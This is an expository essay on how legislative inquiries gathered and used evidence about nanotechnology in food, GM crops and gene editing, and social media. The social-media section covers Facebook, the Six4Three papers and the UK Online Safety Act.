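The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar programme in January 2008 and tried harder to recruit participants. According to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the agency approached over 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, 29 companies or associations had reported 123 materials, many of which existed only for research. Very few supplied studies of the materials' toxicity or of what happens to them in the environment. Only four companies agreed to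 help develop new test data.

The EPA then compared these reports with two public databases. It estimated that firms were probably selling nanoscale forms of about 91 existing chemicals, and participants had reported commercial production of 15 of them. The gap is only approximate because the databases were unreliable, and one relied on manufacturers' own advertising. The EPA still judged the programme a success, but it conceded that gaps in the safety data remained and said it was considering its legal powers to fill them.

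Both schemes gave firms little reason to take part. Reporting took staff time, risked exposing trade secrets and drew attention to a firm's product, and firms faced no penalty for not reporting. The schemes could collect data that firms already held and were willing to share, but regulators most need the data that firms would rather withhold. In 2017, eight years after its interim report, the EPA made reporting compulsory for most makers of nanoscale chemicals. France had required annual reports since 2013, but Britain never made reporting compulsory.

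### The Lords inquiry into food

Peers began their inquiry in February 2009 and limited it to food, because broader reports already existed. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010) lists 38 people who testified in person between March and July 2009. They included officials, toxicologists, research funders, an insurer, food and retail trade bodies, the consumer group Which? and environmental campaigners. Cargill was the only food manufacturer to send written evidence in its own name. One peer later noted that no trade union had given evidence, although workers in nanomaterial factories may have the highest exposure. Krebs declared as interests that he had chaired the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which would have to carry out most of the recommendations, and that he was president of Campden BRI, a food research body that submitted evidence.

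The committee struggled to learn which products were on sale. The Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body, told it that two were on the British market and none were made in Britain, while a Washington research centre listed 84 worldwide. Definitions explained part of the difference. Jones's *Evidence to House of Lords Science and Technology Select Committee inquiry* notes that food is naturally full of nanoscale structures, such as the clumps of protein nanoparticles that give ricotta its texture. A broad definition therefore covers much of ordinary cooking.

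Secrecy was also part of the explanation. A Dutch researcher, Frans Kampers, told the committee that companies were "very, very reluctant" to admit using nanotechnology because they feared how consumers would react, according to the blog 2020 Science. The committee's report, published on 8 January 2010 with 32 recommendations, criticised the industry for this. It argued that companies that seemed secretive could cause the hostile reaction they were trying to avoid, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee criticises food industry over nanotechnologies* (2010). The federation replied that the technology was in its infancy in food and that there was not yet much to communicate, according to Australian Food News' *UK food industry surprised by nanotechnology criticism*.

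The committee recommended that the FSA keep a confidential database of nanomaterials that food companies were researching, with mandatory participation because voluntary schemes had failed. It also recommended a public register of food and packaging on sale that contained approved nanomaterials. It preferred this to labelling every product because it thought labels would not help shoppers choose.

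In March 2010, the UK Government's *Government Response to the Lord's Science & Technology Select Committee Report* accepted the public register but not the mandatory database. The government agreed that firms would be wary of disclosing research voluntarily, but argued that compulsion would need a new law and might drive the research abroad. The coalition that took office in May gave the same reason, and its health minister, Earl Howe, suggested "less dirigiste ways" of getting the information. Krebs complained that the previous government had accepted many recommendations in principle without saying it would act on them.

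The register is weak evidence of the committee's influence. The FSA had told the inquiry at the outset that it was already considering options for a register, and the Washington-based Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (2010) said it had also recommended a public database. Two successive governments declined to adopt the more demanding proposal, a mandatory database.

### "No data, no market"

The European Parliament could do more than recommend, because it shares the power to make EU law. In 2008 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had concluded that existing law covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle. The Parliament disagreed in a resolution of April 2009, prepared by its environment committee. It wanted the rule "no data, no market", which bars firms from selling a substance without supplying safety data, to work for nanomaterials too. REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals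 law, already applied the rule to chemicals in general. The Parliament also called for labels, an inventory of products and a legal definition of nanomaterials.

Some of the EU's rules on nanomaterials predate the resolution, so it cannot have caused them. The food additives regulation, passed in December 2008, requires a new safety assessment when a manufacturer changes an approved additive's particle size. Members of the Parliament also amended the cosmetics bill to include nanomaterial clauses, which they voted for a month before the resolution.

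The European Parliament's clearest effect was on the definition of a nanomaterial. In 2011 the Commission, citing the Parliament's request, recommended a definition covering materials in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. The Lords committee had instead asked for a definition that covered anything below 1,000 nanometres and was based on how a substance interacts with the body, because a particle does not become harmless just by exceeding 100 nanometres. EU food law partly adopted this approach by also covering some larger structures that keep nanoscale properties.

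The EU also rejected the Lords committee's advice on labels. Since December 2014 food companies have had to print "(nano)" after any ingredient that is an engineered nanomaterial. Negotiations over new rules on novel foods (foods that Europeans did not eat in significant amounts before 1997) collapsed in 2011 in a dispute over cloned animals, and new rules took effect only in 2018. The EU-wide inventory never became a compulsory register, and the EU set up an information website instead.

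These were the main rules in force in 2026:

| Rule | What firms must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU food additives regulation | Get a new assessment if an additive's particle size changes | 2010 |
| EU cosmetics regulation | Print "(nano)" in the ingredient list and hold safety data | 2013 |
| French register | Report each year, from 100 grams of a material | 2013 |
| EU food information regulation | Print "(nano)" in the ingredient list | 2014 |
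| US EPA reporting rule | Report existing information about each material once | 2017 |
| EU novel foods regulation | Get approval before selling engineered nanomaterials as food | 2018 |
| REACH, as amended | Supply data on the nanoscale forms of registered chemicals | 2020 |

Great Britain kept the EU rules in its own law when it left. REACH still requires companies to register a substance only if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year, a threshold that many nanomaterials may not reach.

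### Whether existing law was enough

The best defence of governments that passed no special law is that they already regulated the products. The FSA reviewed food law in 2008 and found no major gaps. All food had to be safe, and new ingredients, additives and packaging materials mostly needed approval. Government toxicologists thought standard tests should detect most hazards if scientists adapted them to nanoparticles. The Lords committee heard of no case in which eating nanomaterials had harmed anyone.

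The two products on the British market in 2009 show how far this defence holds. One was a food supplement made of tiny silver particles in water. The European Food Safety Authority lacked the information to finish assessing it, so the supplement was not added to the EU's approved list and could no longer be sold from January 2010. Existing law had in effect applied "no data, no market" to a nanomaterial. The other supplement contained the antioxidant co-enzyme Q10 in particles about 30 nanometres across. The German authorities decided that the production process had not significantly changed the substance's properties, so the product did not need approval as a novel food, even though the manufacturer advertised that the body absorbed it better.

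So existing law worked where it required approval for the whole class of product, and worked badly where somebody first had to decide whether a nanoscale version was new. Research commissioned by the Food Standards Agency found uncertainties of this kind and recommended amendments. The later EU rules mostly settled when a nanoscale version counted as new, which supports a modest version of the defence, in which legislators needed to extend the existing system but not replace it.

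### How well the dilemma fits nanotechnology

Early inquiries helped nanotechnology get research money that its promoters were already seeking. They also contributed to definitions and, more slowly, to reporting duties, but they led to few restrictions. The EU's best-known restriction, the 2022 ban on titanium dioxide as a food colouring, came from a routine review of old additives. European scientists could not rule out that the particles, some of them nanoscale, damaged DNA. British advisers disagreed, and the colouring remained legal in Great Britain.

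Collingridge's first premise is only partly true of nanotechnology. Nobody in 2003 could have listed the dangerous materials, but scientists could have studied how particles pass through the gut, and hardly anyone did. In 2009, five years after the academies had called for work on exposure through eating, a review for Defra found little research on it. Krebs's committee could identify only one British research group active in the field. Border inspectors had no test for nanomaterials in imported food. People could have eaten such products for years without anyone learning much about the effects, so waiting would not have solved the problem.

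The second premise looks weaker still for food ingredients. Manufacturers had used titanium dioxide for decades, yet the EU removed it within months because manufacturers could leave it out of their recipes. Nanotechnology is a collection of materials and techniques, so a government can ban one of them without dismantling an industry. That would not be true of a technology that many others depend on, such as a power grid.

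Governments also had less power early on than the third premise suggests. The materials had no known victims, so few voters demanded limits, and the British government feared that laboratories would move elsewhere if it asked too much of them. Firms without a product on sale had little to lose by staying quiet.

The fourth premise fails wherever a product needs approval before sale. The firm then has to produce evidence about the product before customers depend on it, and the regulator can refuse approval without closing a factory. This approach requires a law that already covers the product. Where firms can sell without prior approval, as many chemical and consumer goods companies can, a government has no review period before sale unless legislators create one.

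## Which evidence counted in inquiries into GM crops

By 1999, farmers in the United States were growing some 30 million hectares of genetically modified (GM) crops, so legislators who studied them soon had plenty of products to examine, whereas the peers who studied nanotechnology in food found hardly any. Scientists make a GM crop by inserting genes in a laboratory, often from another species, so that the plant can, for example, survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat it. Committees differed less over the facts about these plants than over scope, meaning what an inquiry treats as relevant.

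Suppose a company wants to sell an oilseed rape that survives a powerful weedkiller. A toxicologist can test whether the oil is safe to eat, but has no special knowledge of whether farmers should have to buy patented seed every year, whether a neighbouring organic grower should have to accept stray pollen, or whether shoppers should be able to refuse the oil. A committee that excludes these questions leaves them to someone else, or undecided, without having shown that they are unimportant.

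### Narrow and wide scope

Supporters of a narrow scope want officials to judge a crop only on measurable risks to health and the environment. Officials can then apply the same test to every company, and a company that fails it knows what to change. Many other complaints about GM crops apply equally to non-GM crops. For example, farmers also buy new hybrid maize seed every year, because saved seed yields less. If a few firms control too much of the seed market, competition law can deal with them whatever technique they use. A test as loose as "good for farming" would also let ministers refuse any product that had become unpopular.

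Supporters of a wide scope reply that a crop's effects depend on how farmers use it. English Nature, the British government's wildlife adviser, made this argument about weedkiller-tolerant crops. The plants themselves may not harm skylarks, but farmers who can spray throughout the growing season can remove every weed, and the birds lose their food. Assessing environmental risk therefore already requires evidence about farming. Pollen from a GM crop can also reach a neighbouring organic farm, and the grower there can lose customers even if the pollen is harmless. In evidence to a later Commons inquiry, summarised by the STEPS Centre, the social scientists Brian Wynne and Andy Stirling added that public spending on GM crops can lock a country into one way of producing food before anyone has compared the alternatives.

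The arguments for narrow and broad inquiries both have merit, and the right scope probably depends on the body conducting the inquiry. A food safety agency can reasonably consider only toxicology. A legislature deciding whether to allow a technology has less reason to limit itself this way, unless another body with real power is considering the other issues.

A separate dispute concerns what should trigger regulation. Under process-based rules, a crop needs approval because of the technique that produced it. Under product-based rules, it needs approval because of what the plant is or does. Plant breeders have made some crops tolerate weedkillers without inserting genes, by exposing plant cells to chemicals that cause random mutations and selecting the cells that tolerate the weedkiller. Under process-based rules, farmers can grow these crops without GM approval, although they can spray them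 in much the same way as weedkiller-tolerant GM crops. Product-based rules, applied consistently, would require approval for both kinds of crop or for neither.

### The United States and Germany

In June 1983 two subcommittees of the House science committee, one of them chaired by Al Gore, held a hearing on releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Steven Lindow, a plant scientist at Berkeley, wanted to spray crops with bacteria he had altered to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health had approved the test, but its rules bound only institutions that received its funding. Members asked whether anyone could predict what such organisms would do outdoors, and who could stop a private company from releasing them. Martin Alexander, a microbiologist at Cornell, thought harm was unlikely but could be serious. In 1984 the subcommittees' staff recommended that an interagency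 panel review releases.

The White House formed a working group that spring and published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. It divided oversight among agencies that already regulated pesticides, plant pests, chemicals and food, on the view that genetic engineering was not risky in itself. The hearing probably hurried the administration, as did the activist Jeremy Rifkin's lawsuit over Lindow's test, but the administration itself decided to rely on existing law.

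That decision also limited which evidence counted. Congress had not written the laws on pesticides, plant pests and food safety to deal with seed ownership or shoppers' choices, so officials had little reason to hear evidence on either. The Food and Drug Administration announced in 1992 that most GM foods would need no approval before sale. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that the government had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Tests on the maize could not have predicted this, because the failure happened in storage and transport. Congress did not require labels on GM food until 2016. Regulation also depended partly on how a plant was made, since the Department of Agriculture mainly reviewed plants that scientists had made using genetic material from plant pests.

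In Germany, the Bundestag set up an Enquete commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology in 1984. Its members considered medicine, workplace safety and social effects as well as farming. In the commission's January 1987 report, from which the Greens dissented, the majority accepted the technology but wanted a five-year halt to the release of engineered microorganisms and binding law in place of safety guidelines.

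Legislation came only after a court intervened. In November 1989 an administrative court in Hesse held up the chemical company Hoechst's plant for making insulin with engineered bacteria, because no statute expressly allowed such facilities. The Genetic Engineering Act took effect in July 1990, three months after the European Community adopted two directives on genetic engineering. The commission had made the case for a statute, but the court ruling and the directives explain the timing better. The five-year halt did not become law. The Act was process-based and aimed to protect people and promote the technology. In 2004 the Bundestag returned to farming systems and made GM growers liable when their crops caused neighbours to lose sales.

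### New Zealand's Royal Commission

New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification had the widest scope of any inquiry into GM crops in these countries. The government appointed it in 2000, after a petition and pressure from the Green Party, and chose a retired chief justice, a doctor, a scientist and a bishop as its members. They were to consider the country's strategic options, the evidence on risk and uncertainty, liability for damage, intellectual property, ethics, and the Crown's duties to Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. Many Māori objected to mixing genes between species because it interfered with whakapapa, the lines of descent that connect living things.

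More than 100 organisations and individuals had formal standing, which let them call witnesses and question those called by others. They included research institutes, food and farming businesses, Māori groups, environmental campaigners and organic growers. The general public sent more than 10,000 written submissions, most of them against genetic modification. The commissioners also held public meetings and Māori gatherings.

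The commissioners' conclusions in July 2001 did not follow the majority of the submissions. They rejected both a GM-free New Zealand and unrestricted use, and advised the country to preserve its opportunities and proceed with care. For medicine, research, food and crops in turn, they weighed the benefits and risks that the formal participants had described. The public's objections had more influence on the safeguards. The commissioners recommended that a minister assess the effect on farming as a whole before anyone released the first GM crop, that growers of GM and other crops find ways to coexist, and that a new council advise on ethical and cultural questions.

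Ministers imposed a two-year moratorium on commercial release, which the commission had not recommended. A 2003 Act then introduced conditional release, as the commission had recommended, allowing regulators to attach controls to a crop. The government set up the Bioethics Council in 2002, and the next government abolished it in 2009. New Zealand has never grown GM crops commercially. The wide inquiry led to a law that allowed them, but few developers thought the conditions worth the cost. Opponents can reasonably call this a success, but it was not the outcome the commissioners had said they wanted.

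### Three British committees

According to Hansard (1993), Lord Howie told the House of Lords that one of its earlier inquiries had set out to investigate suggestions, largely from industry, that biotechnology rules put British companies at a disadvantage. The next inquiry, by the Lords European Communities Committee, started from a proposed revision of the EU directive on releasing GM organisms. The committee finished its report in late 1998 and published it on 21 January 1999. Davies (1999) reported in *Lords give go-ahead for GM crops* that the committee's members thought the potential benefits far outweighed any risks.

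Lord Reay, who led the inquiry, told the House that May that its members had not directly addressed the ethics because the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was examining them (Hansard, 1999). They relied on the existing approval procedures for food safety, which had impressed them. They were less satisfied with environmental oversight, because government advisers judged each crop separately and nobody considered the combined effect of many approvals. The committee asked for the advisers' remit to cover combined effects and for a new body to consider wider questions, and Reay said the government had since agreed to both. The peers opposed a general moratorium because they could not see what evidence would ever justify lifting it.

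English Nature complained that the peers had "completely failed to grasp" the danger of weedkillers to wildlife, according to edie's *English Nature criticises House of Lords GM report*. Farmers Weekly's *Lords' GM food report 'biased'* (1999) reported campaigners' charge that nine of the twelve peers were farmers or had interests in the food industry. Most of those judging whether the technology was good for farming belonged to one side of the market. That does not make their conclusions wrong, and farmers know things about crops that others don't.

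The Commons Science and Technology Committee began from a different question. It was studying how ministers obtain and use scientific advice, and GM food was its first case study, according to Hansard (2000). The committee's own list of oral evidence names 23 witnesses at eight sessions in March and April 1999. It gives no affiliations, but the posts that most of them held are well known:

| Witnesses | Number |
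|---|---|
| Ministers and their officials | 5 |
| Scientists in the dispute over GM potatoes | 4 |
| Supermarkets (Iceland and Sainsbury's) | 4 |
| Monsanto, a GM seed company | 3 |
| Chairs of the government's scientific advisory committees | 2 |
| English Nature | 2 |
| Probably consumer representatives | 2 |
| Greenpeace | 1 |

Nine of the 23 witnesses came from the government, its advisers or its agencies, and seven came from companies. None appears to have represented farmers. That selection fits an inquiry into official advice, but it would be a poor one for deciding whether Britain should grow GM crops.

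The four scientists took up a whole session. One of them, Árpád Pusztai of the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, had said on television in August 1998 that he had concerns about GM food, and the institute suspended him two days later. His evidence to the House of Commons is in *Minutes of Evidence Taken Before the Science and Technology Committee* (1999). His team had worked on potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that harms insects. In three ten-day trials, he wrote, rats that ate these potatoes showed changes in the weight of some organs, and their immune cells responded less than those of rats that ate ordinary potatoes. After 110 days the immune difference had disappeared, which he attributed to potato toxins depressing the response in both groups. Because earlier work had found the lectin itself apparently harmless to rats, his results, if sound, would point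 to the insertion of the gene as a possible cause, which would be a reason to regulate the process of genetic modification.

edie's *Royal Society rejects Pusztai’s GM research* reports that a Royal Society working group found Pusztai's research flawed in design, execution and analysis and said that nobody should draw conclusions from it. The Royal Society listed the minutes of the committee's session among the evidence it had examined, so the hearing at least helped other scientists to check the claims. *The Lancet* published some of the work that October over the objections of several of its own advisers. According to the BBC (1999), the journal's editor argued that after BSE, the cattle disease that had spread to people, the public no longer trusted scientists' reassurances and wanted open debate.

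Pusztai's remarks on the advisory system were more useful to the inquiry, which was about that system. He told MPs that the advisers relied mainly on data from the companies and apparently could not commission their own tests. He counted only one peer-reviewed paper on the effects of eating GM food. He also said the technology could be made to work, and asked for an independent body that could fund research.

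The MPs' conclusions of May 1999 relied on the official witnesses. *Safety of genetically modified food questioned* (Mitchell, 1999), an article on a socialist website, reports that the MPs saw no evidence that a moratorium was necessary but found "structural weaknesses" in the advisory system and suggested merging two of its committees. Janet Bainbridge, who chaired one of those committees, had told the MPs that a moratorium would achieve nothing (The Independent, 1999). The main lesson they drew from the Pusztai affair was that research institutes should prepare their scientists for media pressure (*MPs urge scientists to resist media*, Times Higher Education, 1999). The government replied six months later.

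The Commons Environmental Audit Committee, which examines the environmental effects of government policy, reached a different conclusion that year. It wanted lay people on the advisory bodies so that ministers would receive ethical as well as scientific advice, and it supported English Nature's call for a moratorium on commercial growing, according to The Independent. English Nature had also appeared before the science committee, but its evidence counted for more in an inquiry about the environment than in one about the quality of scientific advice.

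The government meanwhile began farm-scale trials of GM crops that tolerate weedkillers. Researchers sowed half of each field with the GM crop and half with an ordinary one, and counted weeds and insects. In October 2003 they reported less wildlife in GM beet and spring oilseed rape than in the ordinary crops, but more in GM maize. In March 2004 the Environmental Audit Committee objected that most of the ordinary maize had been sprayed with atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was about to ban, so the trials had compared GM maize with a method that would soon be illegal. The MPs also thought the trials too narrow to justify commercial growing, since they compared GM crops only with the conventional farming of the time.

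Ministers approved the maize in principle within days but attached conditions. By the end of the month Bayer, which owned the variety, had given up on growing it in Britain and blamed the constraints. The committee deserves only part of the credit for those conditions, because the ministers' scientific advisers had raised the problem of atrazine in January. Researchers later calculated that removing atrazine would reduce the maize's advantage but not eliminate it.

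### Why Europe stopped approving crops

By mid-1999 most official verdicts on safety were favourable. But in June the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004.

The committees had asked whether the crops were safe, but many voters were asking whether they could trust official assurances, avoid GM food or gain anything from it. British ministers had reassured people about beef for years before admitting in 1996 that BSE had probably infected humans. Later that year American soya arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not avoid the GM beans. Lord Reay conceded that consumers had seen few GM products attractive enough to make them disregard the risks. Supermarkets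 had less reason than governments to wait for proof of harm. By March 1999 Iceland, Marks and Spencer and Sainsbury's had all said they would remove GM ingredients from their own brands.

EU governments voted on each crop, but if they could not muster the required majority, the Commission could approve it anyway. In January 1997 it approved an insect-resistant maize from Ciba-Geigy that hardly any government except France had supported. In the Lords debate, Lord Shore called the way Brussels made these decisions a scandal. The peers proposed letting each country refuse to grow a crop that the EU had approved. The British government doubted that this was legal, but in 2015, after years of deadlock, the EU adopted a similar right, and most member states soon used it for all or part of their territory. Nothing suggests that the EU took the idea from the Lords.

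Under Directive 2001/18, which replaced the directive that the peers had studied, companies also had to assess indirect, delayed and long-term effects, including those of changes in farming practice. Approvals lasted ten years at most, companies had to monitor crops after sale, and governments had to consult the public. The Commission could also ask ethics committees for advice. Regulations in 2003 required labels on food with more than 0.9 per cent GM content in any ingredient, which met a central demand of the blocking governments. The 2001 directive remained process-based, covering any organism whose genes people had altered in a way that does not occur naturally, but exempting older methods such as random mutation.

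### Gene editing reopens the question

That exemption became hard to defend when scientists learned to edit genes. Tools such as CRISPR, which researchers described in 2012, can make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's DNA without leaving foreign genes behind, so random mutation could in principle have produced the same plant. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops counted as GM organisms and did not qualify for the exemption.

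The Commons Science and Technology Committee had already reached the opposite view of what the law should be. After an inquiry that opened in December 2013, it reported in February 2015 that the EU's rules were not fit for purpose and should be based on a plant's traits. Its chair, Andrew Miller, said that opposition to GM crops in many European countries rested on "values and politics, not science", according to UK Parliament's *EU regulation on GM Organisms not 'fit for purpose'*. He was treating values as an obstacle to evidence, and the inquiry's scope had the same slant. The philosopher Read pointed out in *MPs’ GMO report is a scandalous cave-in to corporate demands* that the preamble to the terms of reference already described GM as one of the technologies that British farming needed.

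The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also heard from Roland Jackson of the Nuffield Council, who said it was important to consider GM alongside other technologies and non-technological solutions. Three years earlier, the Environmental Audit Committee, in its inquiry into sustainable food, had urged the government not to license GM crops until there was proof of their benefits (Driver, 2012, *MPs urge Government caution on GM crops*). The committees' answers are compatible because the Science and Technology Committee asked whether GM crops were riskier than others, while the Environmental Audit Committee asked whether Britain needed them.

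The 2015 report changed little while Britain was in the EU. After Britain left, the government consulted in 2021 on removing gene-edited organisms from the GM rules. Nearly nine in ten individual respondents wanted to keep them under those rules, but most academic institutions did not. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act became law in March 2023 and applies in England to plants and animals whose genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding. The rules for plants took effect on 13 November 2025, so by late 2026 companies could apply to sell such plants as food without a GM approval or a GM label. Further regulations are needed for farm animals. The Act is consistent with the committee's criticism of EU law, but leaving the EU explains its passage much better. The MPs wanted a system based on a plant's traits, whereas the Act still regulates plants by how they could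 have been produced. Britain and the EU agreed in 2025 to negotiate a common regime for food and plant trade, which could oblige England to follow EU rules again.

The EU has since moved in the same direction. Regulation 2026/1388, which the Parliament approved on 17 June 2026, creates two categories of plants (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Plants equivalent to conventional ones will follow a simplified procedure, while others stay under an adapted version of the GM rules. The regulation will apply from 2028. Companies may still patent the plants, with safeguards intended to keep seed affordable (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) thought the vote left farmers, consumers and breeders unprotected. Organic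 farmers may not grow plants from either category.

At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot use the simplified procedure, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Because this exclusion applies however small the genetic change, it makes sense only if legislators also care about how farmers will use the plant, a concern English Nature had raised in 1999.

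New Zealand is still debating how to regulate GM organisms. Its Gene Technology Bill, introduced in December 2024, would create a regulator and make it easier to release gene-edited and GM organisms from the laboratory. *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (Steele, 2026) reports that about 15,000 people made submissions and most opposed the bill, but the health select committee recommended in October 2025 that it proceed. New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, then withheld the votes that the bill needed. The objections would have been familiar to the Royal Commission. Organic exporters feared contamination, Labour wanted the bill to honour Māori perspectives, and the Greens wanted to protect the country's GM-free reputation. William Rolleston, who chairs the research body Genomics Aotearoa, argued in CountryWide's *Is stalled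 gene tech bill leaving NZ behind?* that the existing rules are effectively a moratorium and that New Zealand needs rules in proportion to the risk.

The bill was still waiting for its second reading in August 2026, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse at an election unless the new Parliament revives them. According to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), the governing parties lost their majority in November, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needed the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office.

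## Social media and evidence that companies did not volunteer

Árpád Pusztai could feed GM potatoes to rats without a seed company's permission, but researchers who wanted to know how Facebook affected its users needed the company's cooperation, because the ranking software, the logs of what people saw and the company's own studies were all on its servers. Legislators also came to social media late. Facebook already had about two billion monthly users when the Commons culture committee opened its main inquiry in September 2017. The committees that studied nanotechnology had to guess at future effects, whereas Facebook's effects had already begun and the company had measured some of them, so legislators needed to see its measurements.

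### Volunteered, compelled and leaked evidence

Evidence from inside a company reaches a committee in one of three ways. The company may volunteer it, for instance by sending an executive to testify. A court, a regulator or the committee may compel whoever holds it to hand it over. Or an insider may leak it to a journalist or a legislator.

Volunteered evidence can be accurate and still mislead, because the company selects it. In theory, a sceptical audience can overcome this without any legal power, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981. If buyers know that every seller has tested its product, sellers with good results publish them, and buyers assume that the silent sellers did worse. The best of the silent sellers then gain by publishing too, and this repeats until only the worst stay silent.

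Legislators cannot easily judge what a company has withheld if they do not know what research it has done. In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its internal research on young people's mental health. The company's six-page reply left out its own studies. The senators could complain about the omission, but they could not tell how much it mattered until a newspaper published some of the findings a month later.

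A committee can compel the release of evidence that a company would not volunteer, but only if it knows what to ask for and its order reaches someone who holds the documents. Leaks help a committee know what to ask for, because insiders know which documents exist. But insiders also choose what to disclose, seldom have the underlying data, and may be sued or lose their careers. Congress has since relied on whistleblowers in its AI hearings too.

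### The Six4Three papers

The Commons inquiry began by examining false news and turned to personal data after a leak. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told journalists that the firm had used data harvested from Facebook profiles to target voters. Facebook later estimated that the harvesting had affected up to 87 million people. Wylie gave evidence to the committee within days.

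Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly refused to appear before the committee, as Fortune (2018) reported. He sent his chief technology officer instead. The committee could not enforce a summons against an American in California, so its chair, Damian Collins, said it would issue one when Zuckerberg next entered Britain. In November 2018 the committee invited parliamentarians from nine countries to sit with it as an "International Grand Committee", according to *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport publishes its final report* (Wilkins, 2019). They questioned a Facebook vice-president, who sat beside an empty chair marked with Zuckerberg's name.

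By then the committee had found internal Facebook papers within its reach. It obtained them in these steps:

1. Six4Three, a defunct American company whose app searched friends' photos for swimsuit pictures, had sued Facebook for cutting off its access to data. It obtained the papers through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant documents, according to Tech Monitor. A Californian court sealed them.
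2. Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, travelled to London in November 2018. His lawyers later said he did not know how the committee had found his hotel, and that he had told only the journalist Carole Cadwalladr where he was staying. Citizen Digital noted that the lawyers' court filing gave no evidence that Collins had learned it from Cadwalladr.
3. The Serjeant at Arms, the officer responsible for order in the Commons, went to the hotel with an order for the papers. He gave Kramer two hours to comply, according to ITPro's *Facebook documents seized by parliament's Serjeant at Arms*.
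4. Kramer refused, and the committee threatened him with contempt. Press reports said officials escorted him to Parliament. His lawyers said he went to see Collins without telling them, because he feared that he would be unable to leave the country.
5. In Collins's office, by his lawyers' account, Kramer panicked and copied files onto a USB stick.
6. Facebook protested that the papers were under seal. On 5 December the committee published more than 200 pages of them anyway, as Columbia Journalism Review reported, and parliamentary privilege protected it from legal action in Britain.

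The committee could seize the papers only because a man with copies on his laptop had come to London. A Californian judge then ordered him to surrender the laptop for examination. Collins defended the seizure by arguing that Facebook had refused to answer and that the public had an interest in the papers. But the committee had overridden a foreign court's order by threatening someone who was not the subject of its inquiry, and British companies would object if another parliament did the same to them.

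The papers showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep access to data about users' friends after ending it for most developers. In a 2013 email, Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine, a video app owned by Facebook's competitor Twitter, with the words "Yup, go for it". Facebook said Six4Three had chosen the documents to suit its lawsuit and that they lacked context. The objection was fair, but Facebook could have supplied the missing context by publishing the rest.

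### From the disinformation report to the Online Safety Act

The committee published its final report on 18 February 2019. It had held 23 oral evidence sessions, heard 73 witnesses and asked more than 4,350 questions, according to *Facebook seems willing neither to be regulated nor scrutinised* (2019) from SCL, a British society for technology law. It concluded that Facebook had "intentionally and knowingly" broken data privacy and competition law, according to the Information Professionals Association's *UK's Report on Disinformation* (2019). This finding had no legal effect because the committee was not a court.

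The recommendations had more chance of influencing policy, because ministers were preparing a white paper on online harms, which they published in April 2019. Some of the recommendations reached the statute:

| The committee's proposal | White paper, April 2019 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An independent regulator that can take legal action | Proposed | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
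| A compulsory code of ethics | A duty of care, with codes written by the regulator | Detailed safety duties, with Ofcom codes |
| A levy on companies to pay for regulation | Funding by industry | Fees from larger companies |
| Removal of known sources of disinformation | Disinformation among the listed harms | Duties mainly where content is illegal or harmful to children |
| New rules on electoral advertising | Left to separate work | Not included |

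The committee probably had less influence on the white paper than the match between them suggests. Ministers had promised the white paper and legislation in May 2018, two months before the committee's interim report. WILMap's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019) notes that the final report asked them to put concrete proposals into the "forthcoming" paper. The duty of care came from work by Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, for the Carnegie UK Trust, and other parliamentary committees had taken it up. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote in *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019) that "the age of inadequate self regulation must come to an end". The minister announcing the white paper also said that the era of self-regulation was over, but this was a common phrase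 by 2019. The inquiry probably made it harder for ministers to retreat to a voluntary scheme.

A later joint committee, again chaired by Collins, had a clearer effect on legislation. In December 2021 it reported on the draft Online Safety Bill, which ministers had published that May. The draft covered fraud in users' posts but not in paid advertisements, and covered pornography sites only if users could post on them. The committee asked ministers to close both gaps, and the bill they introduced in March 2022 did so. Ministers also listed the main criminal offences in the bill instead of leaving most of them to later regulations, and shortened the delay before senior managers could face prosecution from about two years to two months. Consumer groups, banks and children's charities had pressed for some of these changes, but ministers had left them out of the draft and accepted them within months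 of the committee's report.

The joint committee had less success with the clause on content that is legal but harmful to adults. It wanted to replace the clause with narrower duties based on existing law. Ministers kept a version of the clause until November 2022, when they dropped it after Conservative MPs objected that it threatened free speech. They instead gave adults tools to filter what they see.

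The Act became law in October 2023. Companies must assess the risk that their services spread illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material such as pornography and the promotion of suicide, with effective age checks for the most harmful kinds. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also now routinely demand the kind of internal papers that the culture committee got by chance, and anyone who answers falsely or destroys evidence commits a crime. The power to demand information was already in the draft bill, so the joint committee does not deserve credit for it.

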